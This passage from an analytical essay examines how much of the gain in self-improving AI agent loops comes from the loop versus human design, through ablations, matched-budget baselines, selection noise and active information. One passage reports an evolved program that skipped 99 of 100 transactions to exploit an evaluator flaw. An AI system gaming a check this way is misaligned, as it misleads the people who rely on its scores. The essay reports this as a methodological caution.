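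The DGM scored 0.0 on paper review when applied unchanged, because its instruction step was written to improve coding ability and referred to GitHub issues. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the instructions by hand to fit the new tasks, and the score rose to 0.590. Every arm of the 2025 experiment had used the original instructions, so its comparisons could not show how much the results depended on them.

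| Version (median of 5 runs) | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, fixed modifier | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The hyperagent system had no such instructions. Its modifier started with a one-line prompt to "Modify any part of the codebase" and access to earlier results. It scored higher than the customised DGM on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the safer reading is that the loop performed about as well without the hand-written instructions.

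The hyperagents did start with a file editor that could show selected lines and replace a single string, two features that the DGM had to add for itself. These features were therefore credited to the loop in the DGM experiment but were designer input in the hyperagent experiment.

### A misleading zero

Paper review has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time, but the starting agent scored 0.0. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent did not give its answers in the required format and had no code to convert them, so the evaluator marked every one wrong. The underlying language model may still have been good at judging papers.

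The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. The hyperagents improved by 0.71 over the starting agent, by about 0.21 over random guessing, which would have scored about 0.5, and by 0.08 over the reviewer that people had already designed. One of the loop's early edits to the paper-review prompt added an instruction to answer with exactly "accept" or "reject", which a designer could have typed into the starting program in a few seconds.

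The same problem affects the ablations. The two hyperagent controls have a median of 0.0 on paper review, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that both self-modification and the archive are necessary. But a median of zero over five runs means only that at least three never got past the output format. In the control without an archive, the confidence interval reaches 0.560, so at least one run got past it and then did about as well as the customised DGM. The results show that the removed mechanisms made the loop more likely to get past the output format, but not how much they add after that.

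The testing procedure made the hurdle higher, because an agent that got none of its first 10 papers right was not tested further in either domain and scored zero on every remaining task. Badly formatted reviews could therefore also hide progress on the robot task. As in the DGM, an arm full of failing agents also spent much less on evaluation than the full system.

Robot reward design is a more informative comparison because the starting agent sometimes produced a working formula. With a fixed modifier, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.213, about half of the full system's gain. That is fairly close to the DGM result, where the system with a fixed modifier gained 19 of the 30 points.

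### A better agent or a better improver?

When a self-improving system's score goes up, the system may have become better at its task or better at producing improvements. Only the second could make progress speed up.

The DGM's designers assumed that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. Their transfer tests measure only programming ability. The designers took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and replaced its language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 59.5%, while the starting agent with the same model scored 19.0%. With o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The improvements were evidently not tailored to one language model.

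The agent from the Polyglot run transferred much less well. It had gained 16.5 points on the full benchmark with o3-mini, but only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality too, which seems generous. In another test, they ran the loop only on Python exercises, and the resulting agent did about as well in other languages as an agent from a run on all the languages.

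None of this tells us whether the evolved agents are better improvers. The hyperagent experiments test it directly. Zhang and colleagues freeze a modifier, give it 50 attempts to improve a task-solving agent, and measure the gain:

imp@50 = test score of the best agent produced − test score of the agent it started from

The researchers picked the best agent on a separate set of validation tasks so that the choice wouldn't inflate the test score. The modifiers came from earlier runs on paper review and robot reward design. The new task was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, and a grade counted as correct if it agreed with a human expert's. A hyperagent has one part that solves tasks and another that modifies the code, so the researchers could also transfer either part alone and reset the other to its starting version.

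| Part carried over from earlier runs | Gain in each of 5 runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Modifying part only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is the clearest evidence here that a loop can improve an improver. All five runs with the transferred modifier did well, and the task-solving part added almost nothing. The modifier had gained some general-purpose features, including a record of each version's score and a memory file of what had gone wrong. Modifiers from the customised DGM produced a median gain of 0.0 on the same task. The hand-written instructions had made the DGM better at reviewing papers but not at improving agents in general.

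The size of the effect is less certain. The starting agent again scored 0.0 because of its output format, so some of the 0.62 comes from producing a valid grade at all. With four possible grades, random guessing would get about a quarter right. A modifier that had learned only to check output formats would therefore appear to produce a large improvement on this test.

Two further results suggest that the advantage is smaller when the starting conditions are better. When Zhang and colleagues let the modifier keep changing for 200 iterations, runs with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and runs from scratch reached 0.610, not a significant difference. They also started one run from an existing human-designed grader combined with a transferred modifier. After 200 iterations, accuracy had risen from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test set and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. An improved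 modifier seems to save a lot of time at the beginning, particularly if the starting agent is broken, but it is unclear whether it also raises the level the system eventually reaches.

### Parts that were tuned together

People usually write a loop's prompts and set its thresholds and budgets to suit the complete system, so removing one part leaves the others with settings that may no longer make sense. Those settings then cause part of the drop in performance, which makes the missing part look more important than it is. For example, the DGM without an archive builds on its latest agent, but someone who had planned from the start to do without an archive would have told it to build on its best one.

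The fairest remedy is to retune every arm after the removal, but this takes many more runs. An option that takes fewer is to report the result as a property of the combination. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that evolves programs much as AlphaEvolve does, using several separate populations, a mixture of language models and three ways of generating new candidates. From ablations on a set of algorithm-design tasks, its developers conclude that the results came from the parts working together and that no single part was the key. If that is right, most of the gain comes from interaction between the parts, so there is no clear way to assign each part a share.

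Sometimes an ablation contradicts the designers' expectations. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that must write a hypothesis and a prediction before each change to a program, then fill in a worksheet comparing the prediction with the outcome. The researchers had the impression that these steps led to more coherent ideas and better results, but their ablation against a minimal loop showed that the structure was not what made the system work. The agent's ideas may have become more coherent without improving its scores, and a controlled comparison is stronger evidence about scores than the researchers' impression.

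AlphaEvolve's published ablations mix the two kinds of experiment. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, removed five things from the system, one at a time:

- **Evolution.** The language model sees the same initial program every time, instead of the best programs found so far.
- **Evolving prompts.** The system can no longer rewrite the instructions that it gives the model.
- **Context.** The prompt contains no background on the problem.
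- **Whole-file changes.** The system can rewrite only one function, the one that scores solutions during the search.
- **Large models.** A single small model makes all the proposals.

Only the first two ablations freeze a mechanism of the loop. Removing the context is an input ablation like the ones on circle packing, and the last two restrict the search space and the proposer, both of which people choose. The team tested all five on a search for faster ways to multiply matrices. On the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, they tested only the removal of evolution and the removal of context.

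Novikov and colleagues report that each component made a significant difference. They show the results as curves, averaged over several targets with three runs each, and do not state any effect sizes in the text. The curves are more informative than the DGM's comparison because they plot each arm's score against the fraction of the compute budget used, so a reader can see whether an arm had stopped improving or had just started more slowly.

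Like the DGM's ablations, AlphaEvolve's don't measure the effect of what they hold fixed. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper credits two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, with suggesting most of the open problems on which the system made its discoveries and advising on how to formulate them. None of the five experiments changes the formulation, so a good one would raise every curve, and its effect would not appear in the differences between them.

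The arm without evolution is the most useful for separating the loop's contribution from the language model's. It repeatedly prompts the same model to improve the same starting program. The gap between this arm and the full system estimates how much AlphaEvolve gained by building on its earlier attempts, though only for two problems.

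## Would blind sampling with the same budget have done as well?

The AlphaEvolve arm without evolution uses best-of-n, which draws n independent candidates from the same proposer and keeps the best. The process can't learn from earlier attempts, but its results still improve as n grows. A self-improvement loop that makes hundreds of attempts benefits from the same effect. To find out what a loop adds beyond that, researchers run best-of-n as a matched-budget baseline, a simpler method that gets the same amount of some resource, such as dollars.

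### Why more attempts give better results

Suppose each attempt solves a problem with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500. A language model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will therefore almost certainly solve it at some point in a 500-step loop, even if it learns nothing from earlier steps.

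The same thing happens when candidates get a score instead of a pass or fail. Let F(x) be the probability that one candidate scores below x. All n candidates score below x with probability F(x)<sup>n</sup>, which shrinks as n grows, so the expected best score goes up. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best rises like this:

| Number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
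| Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.16 | 2.43 | 3.24 |

In blind sampling, the first ten candidates add about as much to the best score as the next 990. A graph of the best score so far will therefore climb steeply and then flatten, much like a learning curve.

Blind sampling does badly when a solution needs several unlikely things at once. Suppose a program needs five changes and the proposer gets each one right one time in ten. Blind sampling gets all five right in one attempt out of 100,000, on average. A loop that works on one change at a time and keeps each correct one needs about ten tries per change, or 50 in all. The loop has this advantage only if the evaluator scores partial progress.

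### When the improvement is luck

Best-of-n gives a real improvement if the candidates differ in quality and the evaluator measures them accurately. In circle packing, for example, a program can score a candidate by adding up the radii. With a noisy evaluator, part of the apparent improvement is not real, an effect often called selection noise.

Imagine that a loop produces 80 agents, all of which would solve exactly 40% of tasks in the long run, and tests each one once on 60 tasks. The standard error of each measured score is

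√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. The best of 80 scores is on average 2.43 standard errors above the truth, which is about 15 points. The loop would report an agent that scores 55%, when no agent is better than any other.

This assumes that each agent has an independent 40% chance on every task. In practice some tasks are easy for every agent and others are impossible, so scores vary less and the illusion is smaller.

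The same arithmetic applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine. If none of its 80 agents had been better than the starting agent, the best of them would still have scored about 7 points higher by chance on 200 SWE-bench tasks. Such luck could explain some of the 30-point gain, but not all of it.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, studied how to reduce selection noise without testing every candidate on every task. Each run made 80 proposals. They tested the first ten candidates on all 300 tasks and simulated testing the rest on 60. When two candidates' full scores were within 3 points of each other, testing them on different random tasks ranked them correctly 63% of the time. Testing all candidates on the same tasks, chosen because earlier candidates' results on them had differed, raised this to 73%.

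Sharing tasks helps because the variance of the difference between two candidates' scores on k shared tasks is

(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / k

Similar agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so when they are tested on a shared set, their scores have positive covariance and the difference between them is less noisy. With separate sets of tasks, the covariance term disappears. Luo and colleagues also retested the leading candidates on more tasks before choosing a winner. Their full method used about half as many evaluations as testing everything, and its final agents scored higher on average in most settings.

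### Random search in neural architecture search

Researchers had a similar argument in the late 2010s over neural architecture search, in which an algorithm proposes a neural network, trains it, and uses the result to propose a better one. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that the designers of two leading methods had compared them with very weak random baselines. The baseline was a single random network for ENAS, and for DARTS it was eight on one benchmark and 24 on another.

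Li and Talwalkar gave random search a budget similar to that of DARTS. On one benchmark, the task was to predict the next word in a text. People had already decided most of the network's structure, and the search only had to design a small repeated unit with eight nodes. Each node takes its input from an earlier node and applies one of four functions, so there are about 2.6 billion possible units. Random search sampled uniformly from these, trained every network briefly, continued with the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this. It tested over 300 networks in the two GPU-days that DARTS needed.

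| Method | Test perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random search as run by the designers of DARTS | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| ENAS, published result | 56.3 |
| DARTS, published result | 55.7 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| Best network designed by hand | 54.4 |

The stronger baseline reduced DARTS's lead from 3.7 points to 0.7. The version with shared weights, in which all candidate networks reuse one set of trained parameters, did slightly better than DARTS. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated that search with different random seeds, it reached only 56.5, so the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the methods. The hand-designed network isn't quite comparable because it has an improved final layer that the others lack.

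Random search did so well partly because people had filled the search space with components they knew worked. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random search, which draws many networks and keeps the best, from random sampling, which draws one and returns it. The average result of random sampling shows how good the search space is before any search, so it is one of the few baselines that measure something designers did. In a well-designed space, random sampling alone can perform strongly.

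Another reason, given in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), is that performance usually depends on only a few settings. If only one of two settings matters, nine trials on a three-by-three grid test three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. This explains why random search beats a grid, but it is less informative about algorithms that learn from their results.

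Random search doesn't always do as well. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), it was tested on NASBench-101, a benchmark that records the accuracy of every network in its search space. Random search reached 93.66% on average after training 2,000 networks, while the best network available scored 94.18%. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) cites studies in which random search performed badly on large, diverse search spaces, though it still recommends it as a baseline. These findings fit the arithmetic above, since p is high in a narrow space full of good networks and almost any method succeeds there.

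### Equal-budget tests of code evolution

The two simple methods in Gideoni and colleagues' prompt experiment were designed as baselines of this kind. Independent sampling sends the same prompt to a language model many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, and shows them with their scores to the model when it writes the next batch. It does this for ten generations before starting again. Only independent sampling is blind, because sequential sampling builds on earlier attempts, even though it ignores the scores when choosing which programs to show.

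They compared these methods with more complex systems on four kinds of task. The last two columns show the number of tasks on which each simple method matched or beat the complex system.

| Tasks | Resource held equal | Complex system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
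| Ten optimisation problems (ALE-Bench LITE) | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Designing an agent for a mathematics exam | Roughly, the number of agents tested | ShinkaEvolve and ADAS | Tied with ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

Gideoni and colleagues correctly conclude that at least one of the two baselines matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting. But choosing the better baseline after seeing the results is itself a small case of best-of-n. Independent sampling alone had more mixed results.

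On the mathematical problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Some of the losses were tiny, such as 0.3811 against 0.3810, and ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so a repeat could change the count. One of the wins was on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where independent sampling found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402. Mathematicians already knew of an arrangement with 592, and AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, found 593. Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve both fell far short of these, so this win is weak evidence that blind sampling is good enough.

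We can estimate how blind sampling would do on smaller budgets without running it again. Suppose that c of the n programs in a pool match ShinkaEvolve's score. A random selection of k of them contains at least one match with probability

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 10 of 2,000 programs match, a budget of 200 programs succeeds about 65% of the time. Using this formula and a similar calculation for sequential sampling, Gideoni and colleagues found that both baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at all budgets up to $20. They expect this to hold at larger budgets too, and point to later work in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

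The experiment on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions a year, shows the effect of selection noise. Each search method had to write an agent that could call a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. Each method chose its best agent by score on the 2024 questions, with every question answered three times. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the chosen agents on the 2025 questions.

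All the automatically designed agents lost more than 10 points between the two exams. Majority voting, a much simpler agent that asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 and scored highest on the 2025 exam. The 2025 questions may be harder, and majority voting's drop suggests by how much. Selection noise is the most likely explanation for the rest of the designed agents' drop. By the arithmetic above, if 50 agents all had a true score of 40%, the best of them would score almost 12 points too high on 90 answers.

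Gideoni and colleagues then ran the chosen agents ten times each. ShinkaEvolve's agent beat the one from independent sampling with a probability of 0.49, or about even odds. When they retested the most promising fifth of the sampled agents before choosing one, independent sampling found an agent about as good as majority voting over ten answers. Evaluating agents more carefully helped more here than using a more complex search.

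Blind sampling did worst on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions. There, blind sampling matched or beat AIDE, an earlier agent from the company behind AIDE², on only two of ten competitions. Programs written in one go almost never ran, because the datasets had quirks that the competition descriptions didn't mention. Gideoni and colleagues had to let the model debug each program until it worked, so even the "independent" attempts used some feedback.

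On ALE-Bench LITE, both baselines clearly beat ShinkaEvolve. One possible reason is that ShinkaEvolve uses some of its 50 programs for small edits. Another is that it builds new programs on earlier ones, so an early bad choice can carry over into later programs, which can't happen with independent samples.

### Learning from earlier designs

ADAS, introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), was one of the complex systems in the exam experiment. It uses a "meta-agent", a language model that writes new agents as code, tests them and adds them to an archive. The meta-agent reads the whole archive before writing each new agent, which is meant to help it learn from past designs.

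El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested that theory in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They gave a meta-agent seven hand-designed agents and their scores, then varied what else it could read. In the cumulative version, as in ADAS, it saw every earlier design. In the parallel version it saw only the original seven, so each new agent was an independent draw. In the evolutionary version it saw the seven best agents so far. The table gives averages over four question-answering benchmarks and three runs.

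| Version | Best agent on training questions | Average of the best 15 on training questions | Best agent on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-designed agent | – | – | 49.0 |
| Cumulative (as in ADAS) | 55.0 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Parallel (independent draws) | 60.0 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolutionary | 60.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 |

The system did worse when it read every earlier design than when it read none. El and colleagues recommend the evolutionary version, which improved on the ADAS approach. But it scored 0.7 points below independent draws on test questions, a gap too small to separate the two methods with only three runs.

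The evolutionary version produced better agents on average, as the middle column shows, but they were more alike. El and colleagues counted the questions that at least one designed agent answered correctly, and the count was highest for the parallel version. The best score among n candidates depends on their average and their spread, so a loop that raises the average but narrows the spread can leave the best score unchanged.

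### What a tie leaves unmeasured

If blind sampling does as well as a loop, the loop's extra machinery, such as its archive and its rule for choosing parents, added little. This doesn't show that the designers deserve the credit instead, because the comparison, like the loop ablations, can't measure the effect of what both sides share, which here includes the designers' evaluator, prompt and search space.

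In El and colleagues' results, the best hand-designed agent scored 49.0, independent draws raised the score to 55.9, and building on new designs lowered it by 0.7. The meta-agent that produced the 6.9-point gain had seven hand-designed agents in its input, and only an input ablation would show how much they contributed.

"Blind" also means different things in these experiments. A random network in architecture search reflects human knowledge only through the search space, while a program sampled from Gemini 2.5 Pro also reflects what the model learned in training, much of it from text people wrote. Blind sampling from a strong language model is therefore a much harder baseline to beat than the random fleets Lenat dismissed, and it will get harder as models improve.

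### When building on earlier attempts helps

The best evidence that iteration matters comes from *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026), which reports 1,750 experiments on improving prompts and short programs. In each round, a language model received a prompt or program with feedback, such as four of its failures and the correct answers, and wrote a new version. In the restart arm, the model always edited the starting version and the run kept the best result, which is best-of-n with some feedback. In the parent arm, the model edited the best version so far. Both arms were capped at eight evaluations for prompts and twelve for programs.

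Across seven tasks, building on the parent gave an average accuracy 0.238 higher than restarting did. Even with a summary of every failure in each round, the restart arm reached only 0.789, compared with 0.946 for the parent arm, which was shown just four failures. Replacing the proposer with a larger model, GPT-4.1, didn't help either arm.

The effect varied widely between tasks. On two of the seven, interpreting dates and judging sentences that contain negation, it was −0.002 and +0.010. The model already got 100% and 90% on these without any feedback, so there was little to learn. The largest gain, 0.492, came from writing customer-support replies that had to follow an invented company's policies, which the model had never seen and could not guess through more sampling.

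Yang and Shi explain the gain as a kind of memory. The restarting model often saw the same four failures every round and could fix only those. In the parent arm, each fix stayed in the prompt, so solved cases dropped off the list and new failures took their place. This is a practical case of the earlier five-changes example. Most of the tasks required the model to discover hidden rules from feedback, and Yang and Shi acknowledge that the setup of their two programming tasks favours methods that accumulate rules. The 0.238 gain therefore applies to tasks of this type and might be much smaller elsewhere.

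They also tested on Banking77, a public dataset of customers' questions that the model has to sort into categories. The starting prompt didn't name the 12 categories, so the model could learn the names only from its failures. The parent arm did poorly at first, and in the logs, the proposer often failed to write the names into the prompt. Yang and Shi added one sentence telling the proposer to copy every task-specific fact from the feedback.

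| Accuracy on Banking77 | Restart each round | Build on the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.225 | 0.372 |
| With the added sentence | 0.317 | 0.856 |

This has the same structure as the invented example of the engineer's advice and the overnight loop. The sentence alone adds 0.092 and building on the parent alone adds 0.147. The interaction is much larger than either:

0.856 − 0.372 − 0.317 + 0.225 = 0.392

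With the sentence, the restart arm put four category names into its prompt in every run, while the parent arm collected 11.7 of the 12 on average. So the loop's memory is worth 0.147 or 0.539, depending on whether a person has added that sentence. Yang and Shi wrote it after reading the logs from this task, and GEPA, a rival system, already had a similar instruction. On another public benchmark, where the starting prompt contained all the answer options, the same sentence lowered the parent arm's accuracy from 0.653 to 0.592.

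Luo and colleagues also found that agents barely improved over a run on two question-answering benchmarks if the proposer received no scores. Scores from a random subset of tasks worked nearly as well as scores from all tasks.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares iteration with expert knowledge on a mobile network task. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide a network's capacity among several services. Four of the services had guaranteed speeds, but the network couldn't meet all the guarantees at once, so each program had to choose among them. Each run had 64 proposals. Prompting alone drew 64 independent programs and kept the best. Evolution from scratch drew 16, then made 12 rounds of four edits to the best programs so far. The scores are averages over ten runs, measured on simulated conditions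 that the search had not used.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple fixed-threshold program | −0.016 |
| Best of 64 independent programs | 0.158 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 |
| Evolution starting from the fixed-threshold program | 0.529 |
| Rule written by hand by an expert | 0.613 |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 0.677 |
| Reference program that knows the true state of the network | 1.052 |

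Evolution from scratch scored about twice as high as blind sampling. The runs varied a lot, so the gap of 0.169 is only about two standard errors, though it is in the direction we'd expect if iteration helps. The expert's rule beat both by a wide margin without any search, and 64 proposals starting from that rule added only 0.064.

The fixed-threshold program scores worse than anything else in the table, yet evolution did much better starting from it than from scratch. Its code contained the formula linking signal quality to data speed, which the prompt didn't include. A starting program's score can therefore be a poor guide to how much its designers contributed.

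Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari did not give the expert's rule to the blind sampler, so we don't know whether 64 independent edits of that rule would have produced the same improvement. They did show that people could still improve a program after the search. In one evolved program, they found a number that made it overestimate data speeds fivefold, and correcting it raised the program's worst-case score from 0.32 to 0.73. They measured this on the conditions used in the search, so the gain may be smaller under other conditions.

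### One run or forty

A comparison between methods can also depend on how many times each one runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each system ran 40 times per task with different random seeds, for 200 steps each time. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data between cloud servers cheaply, the ranking changed completely:

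| System | Average of one run (× 1,000) | Best of 40 runs (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

This can happen because the best of many runs depends on how much the scores vary as well as on their average. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and method A averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 2, while method B averages 47 with a standard deviation of 4. A usually wins if each runs once. With 40 runs each, the expected best is 50 + 2.16 × 2 = 54.3 for A and 47 + 2.16 × 4 = 55.6 for B. EvoX was like B, with a low average and some very good runs. On a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle, AdaEvolve was also ahead on a single run, but EvoX was ahead with 40.

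The better method for Cloudcast depends on the number of runs a person can do. AdaEvolve is the better choice for one run, and EvoX is the better choice for 40. Researchers commonly report one run per method, which only helps readers who plan to do a single run.

Oved and colleagues also used their runs to find the best way to split a fixed budget between more runs and longer runs. The options range from best-of-n, which is many runs of one step each, to a single long loop. On a task about scheduling requests to language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. The useful amount of iteration therefore differed a lot between the two systems, even though they used the same language model.

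Running a method more times also gives it more chances to find a flaw in the evaluator. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. The program scheduled one transaction out of 100 and skipped the rest, and the evaluator didn't check for skipped transactions. Two of the 40 runs found this flaw. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of finding it, while a batch of 40 has an 87% chance. Best-of-n then selects the program that exploits the flaw, because it has the highest score.

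### Choosing what to hold equal

The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations involved a choice between giving each method equal iterations and giving each equal spending. Researchers can also match other resources, and each choice of resource favours different methods.

| Resource held equal | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Dollars | Favours methods with short prompts and cheap models, because programs from earlier rounds make each prompt longer |
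| Evaluations | Ignores the cost of writing candidates, which suits tasks where testing is the main expense |
| Hours | Favours independent sampling if many computers are available, because the attempts can run at the same time |
| Tuning effort | Shows whether a method is better or has only received more of its designers' attention |

On the mathematical problems in the study by Gideoni and colleagues, the two baselines took 1 to 3 hours and ShinkaEvolve took about 10, for the same $20. A comparison with equal running time would therefore have favoured the baselines more strongly. In the exam experiment, testing one agent cost between $1 and $10 and writing it cost almost nothing, so it made sense to limit the comparison by the number of agents tested.

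On Banking77, the verdict could depend on how the budget is measured. Yang and Shi gave GEPA and their own loop the same maximum number of calls to the model that did the sorting. Before they added their sentence, GEPA scored 0.664 and their loop scored 0.372. But in a typical run GEPA used about 107,000 tokens (the units of text that determine the price), and their loop used about 39,000. With as many tokens as GEPA, their loop could have run nearly three times, and we don't know whether the best of three runs would have caught up.

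A search budget also leaves out the cost of running the agent that the search produces. El and colleagues added the cost of designing an agent to the cost of running it, and asked when an automatically designed agent becomes cheaper per correct answer than a hand-designed one. On two of the four benchmarks, this took about 15,000 questions. On the other two, the automatically designed agents never became cheaper, because they cost more to run and were not sufficiently better to make up for it.

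Tuning effort is the hardest resource to match, and it matters most for attribution because it consists of human work. With its default settings, ShinkaEvolve was not competitive with the baselines on the mathematical problems, so Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of them, including how long the model could reason before answering. They say they did not thoroughly tune their own baselines. Li and Talwalkar tried four versions of random search with shared weights, changing settings such as the batch size and network size, before reaching their best result. Their final networks also used training settings that the designers of DARTS had tuned for a DARTS network. Measuring budgets in dollars or GPU-days leaves out all of this work. Researchers could at least try the same number of configurations for each method and report that number.

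## How many bits of the answer did the designers supply?

Scores from different tests have no common unit. Nobody can say whether the 11 points that self-modification added on SWE-bench are worth more than the 0.0039 that a better formulation added on the uncertainty inequality. Active information avoids the problem because it depends only on how often each method succeeds. If blind sampling succeeds with probability p and the actual search succeeds with probability q, then

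active information = log<sub>2</sub>(q / p)

Each bit doubles the chance of success, so ten bits multiply it by about a thousand. Suppose blind sampling finds a working program about once in a million tries (p = 2<sup>−20</sup>) and a loop succeeds half the time (q = 2<sup>−1</sup>). The ratio q/p is 2<sup>19</sup>, so the loop has 19 bits of active information.

The measure comes from *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009), which illustrates it with a combination lock that has five wheels of ten digits. A thief with time for eight tries has a chance of 8 in 100,000, which is a difficulty of 13.6 bits. If the thief learns that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the difficulty drops to 8.6 bits. The tip therefore supplies 5 bits, one for each wheel.

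A false tip has negative active information, because it makes success less likely than blind guessing. A tip can also be true in general but false in a particular case. Knowing how often each letter occurs in English saves about 0.7 bits per character when guessing an English text, but it would be misleading in a search for a passage from *Gadsby*, a novel written without the letter E.

The baseline can also be the same system without the designers' help. The expert prompt for circle packing raised ShinkaEvolve's success rate from one run in three to three in three, so it was worth log<sub>2</sub>(3) ≈ 1.6 bits. With so few runs, that figure is very uncertain. By the usual 95% intervals, the true success rate could be as low as 29% with the prompt and anywhere from 1% to 91% without it, so the prompt could be worth almost seven bits, or it could lower the success rate.

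The bit count also depends on the number of attempts. As long as success stays unlikely, Q blind attempts add about log<sub>2</sub>(Q) bits over a single attempt. If the 19-bit loop made 1,024 attempts, 10 of its bits could be matched by blind search with the same number of attempts, and only 9 come from searching better than blindly. Any bit count should therefore include the number of attempts on both sides.

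### The intelligent design dispute

William Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of a designer's work that natural selection can't explain. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this claim. The 2009 paper appeared in an engineering journal and doesn't mention intelligent design. But Dembski presented it on his blog as an argument for intelligent design, as Felsenstein (2009) pointed out in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*.

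The argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Averaged over every possible way of scoring a set of candidates, all search algorithms that never test the same candidate twice do equally well, including blind sampling. Dembski and Marks infer that a search that beats blind sampling must contain information about the problem, and that the programmer supplied it. They therefore think it is wrong to say that evolutionary algorithms create new information.

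Dembski and Marks's main example is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that evolves a random string into the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters from an alphabet of 27, so random typing needs about 10<sup>40</sup> tries. Felsenstein reports that one version of the program needs about 728 tries, which gives about 124 bits of active information. In this case they are plainly right about the source of the information, since the evaluator compares each string with a copy of the target that the programmer typed in.

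With colleagues, they later examined more ambitious simulations of evolution, including one that builds programs from simple logic gates. They traced each simulation's success to problem-specific information in its set-up, and found that the algorithms often used this information inefficiently. The creator of ev, one of these simulations, objected that he had never claimed that an unguided search could create information, since evolution combines variation with selection.

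Dembski and Marks then asked where a good search comes from. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they treat the choice of a search method as a search in its own right. The theorem that came out of this work, in a later paper with Winston Ewert, is simple to derive. Describe each search by the probability that it ends on each candidate. If we choose among all such searches at random, without favouring any candidate, the average chance of success is p. Suppose that a fraction x of the searches succeed with probability at least q. Those searches alone contribute at least x × q to the average, so x × q cannot exceed p, and

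x ≤ p / q

At most one search in 2<sup>19</sup> can therefore be as good as the 19-bit loop, and finding one by blind choice takes at least 19 bits. Dembski calls this conservation of information. *Nature's Missing Law of Information* introduces his 2025 monograph, subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information".

### What the critics accept and reject

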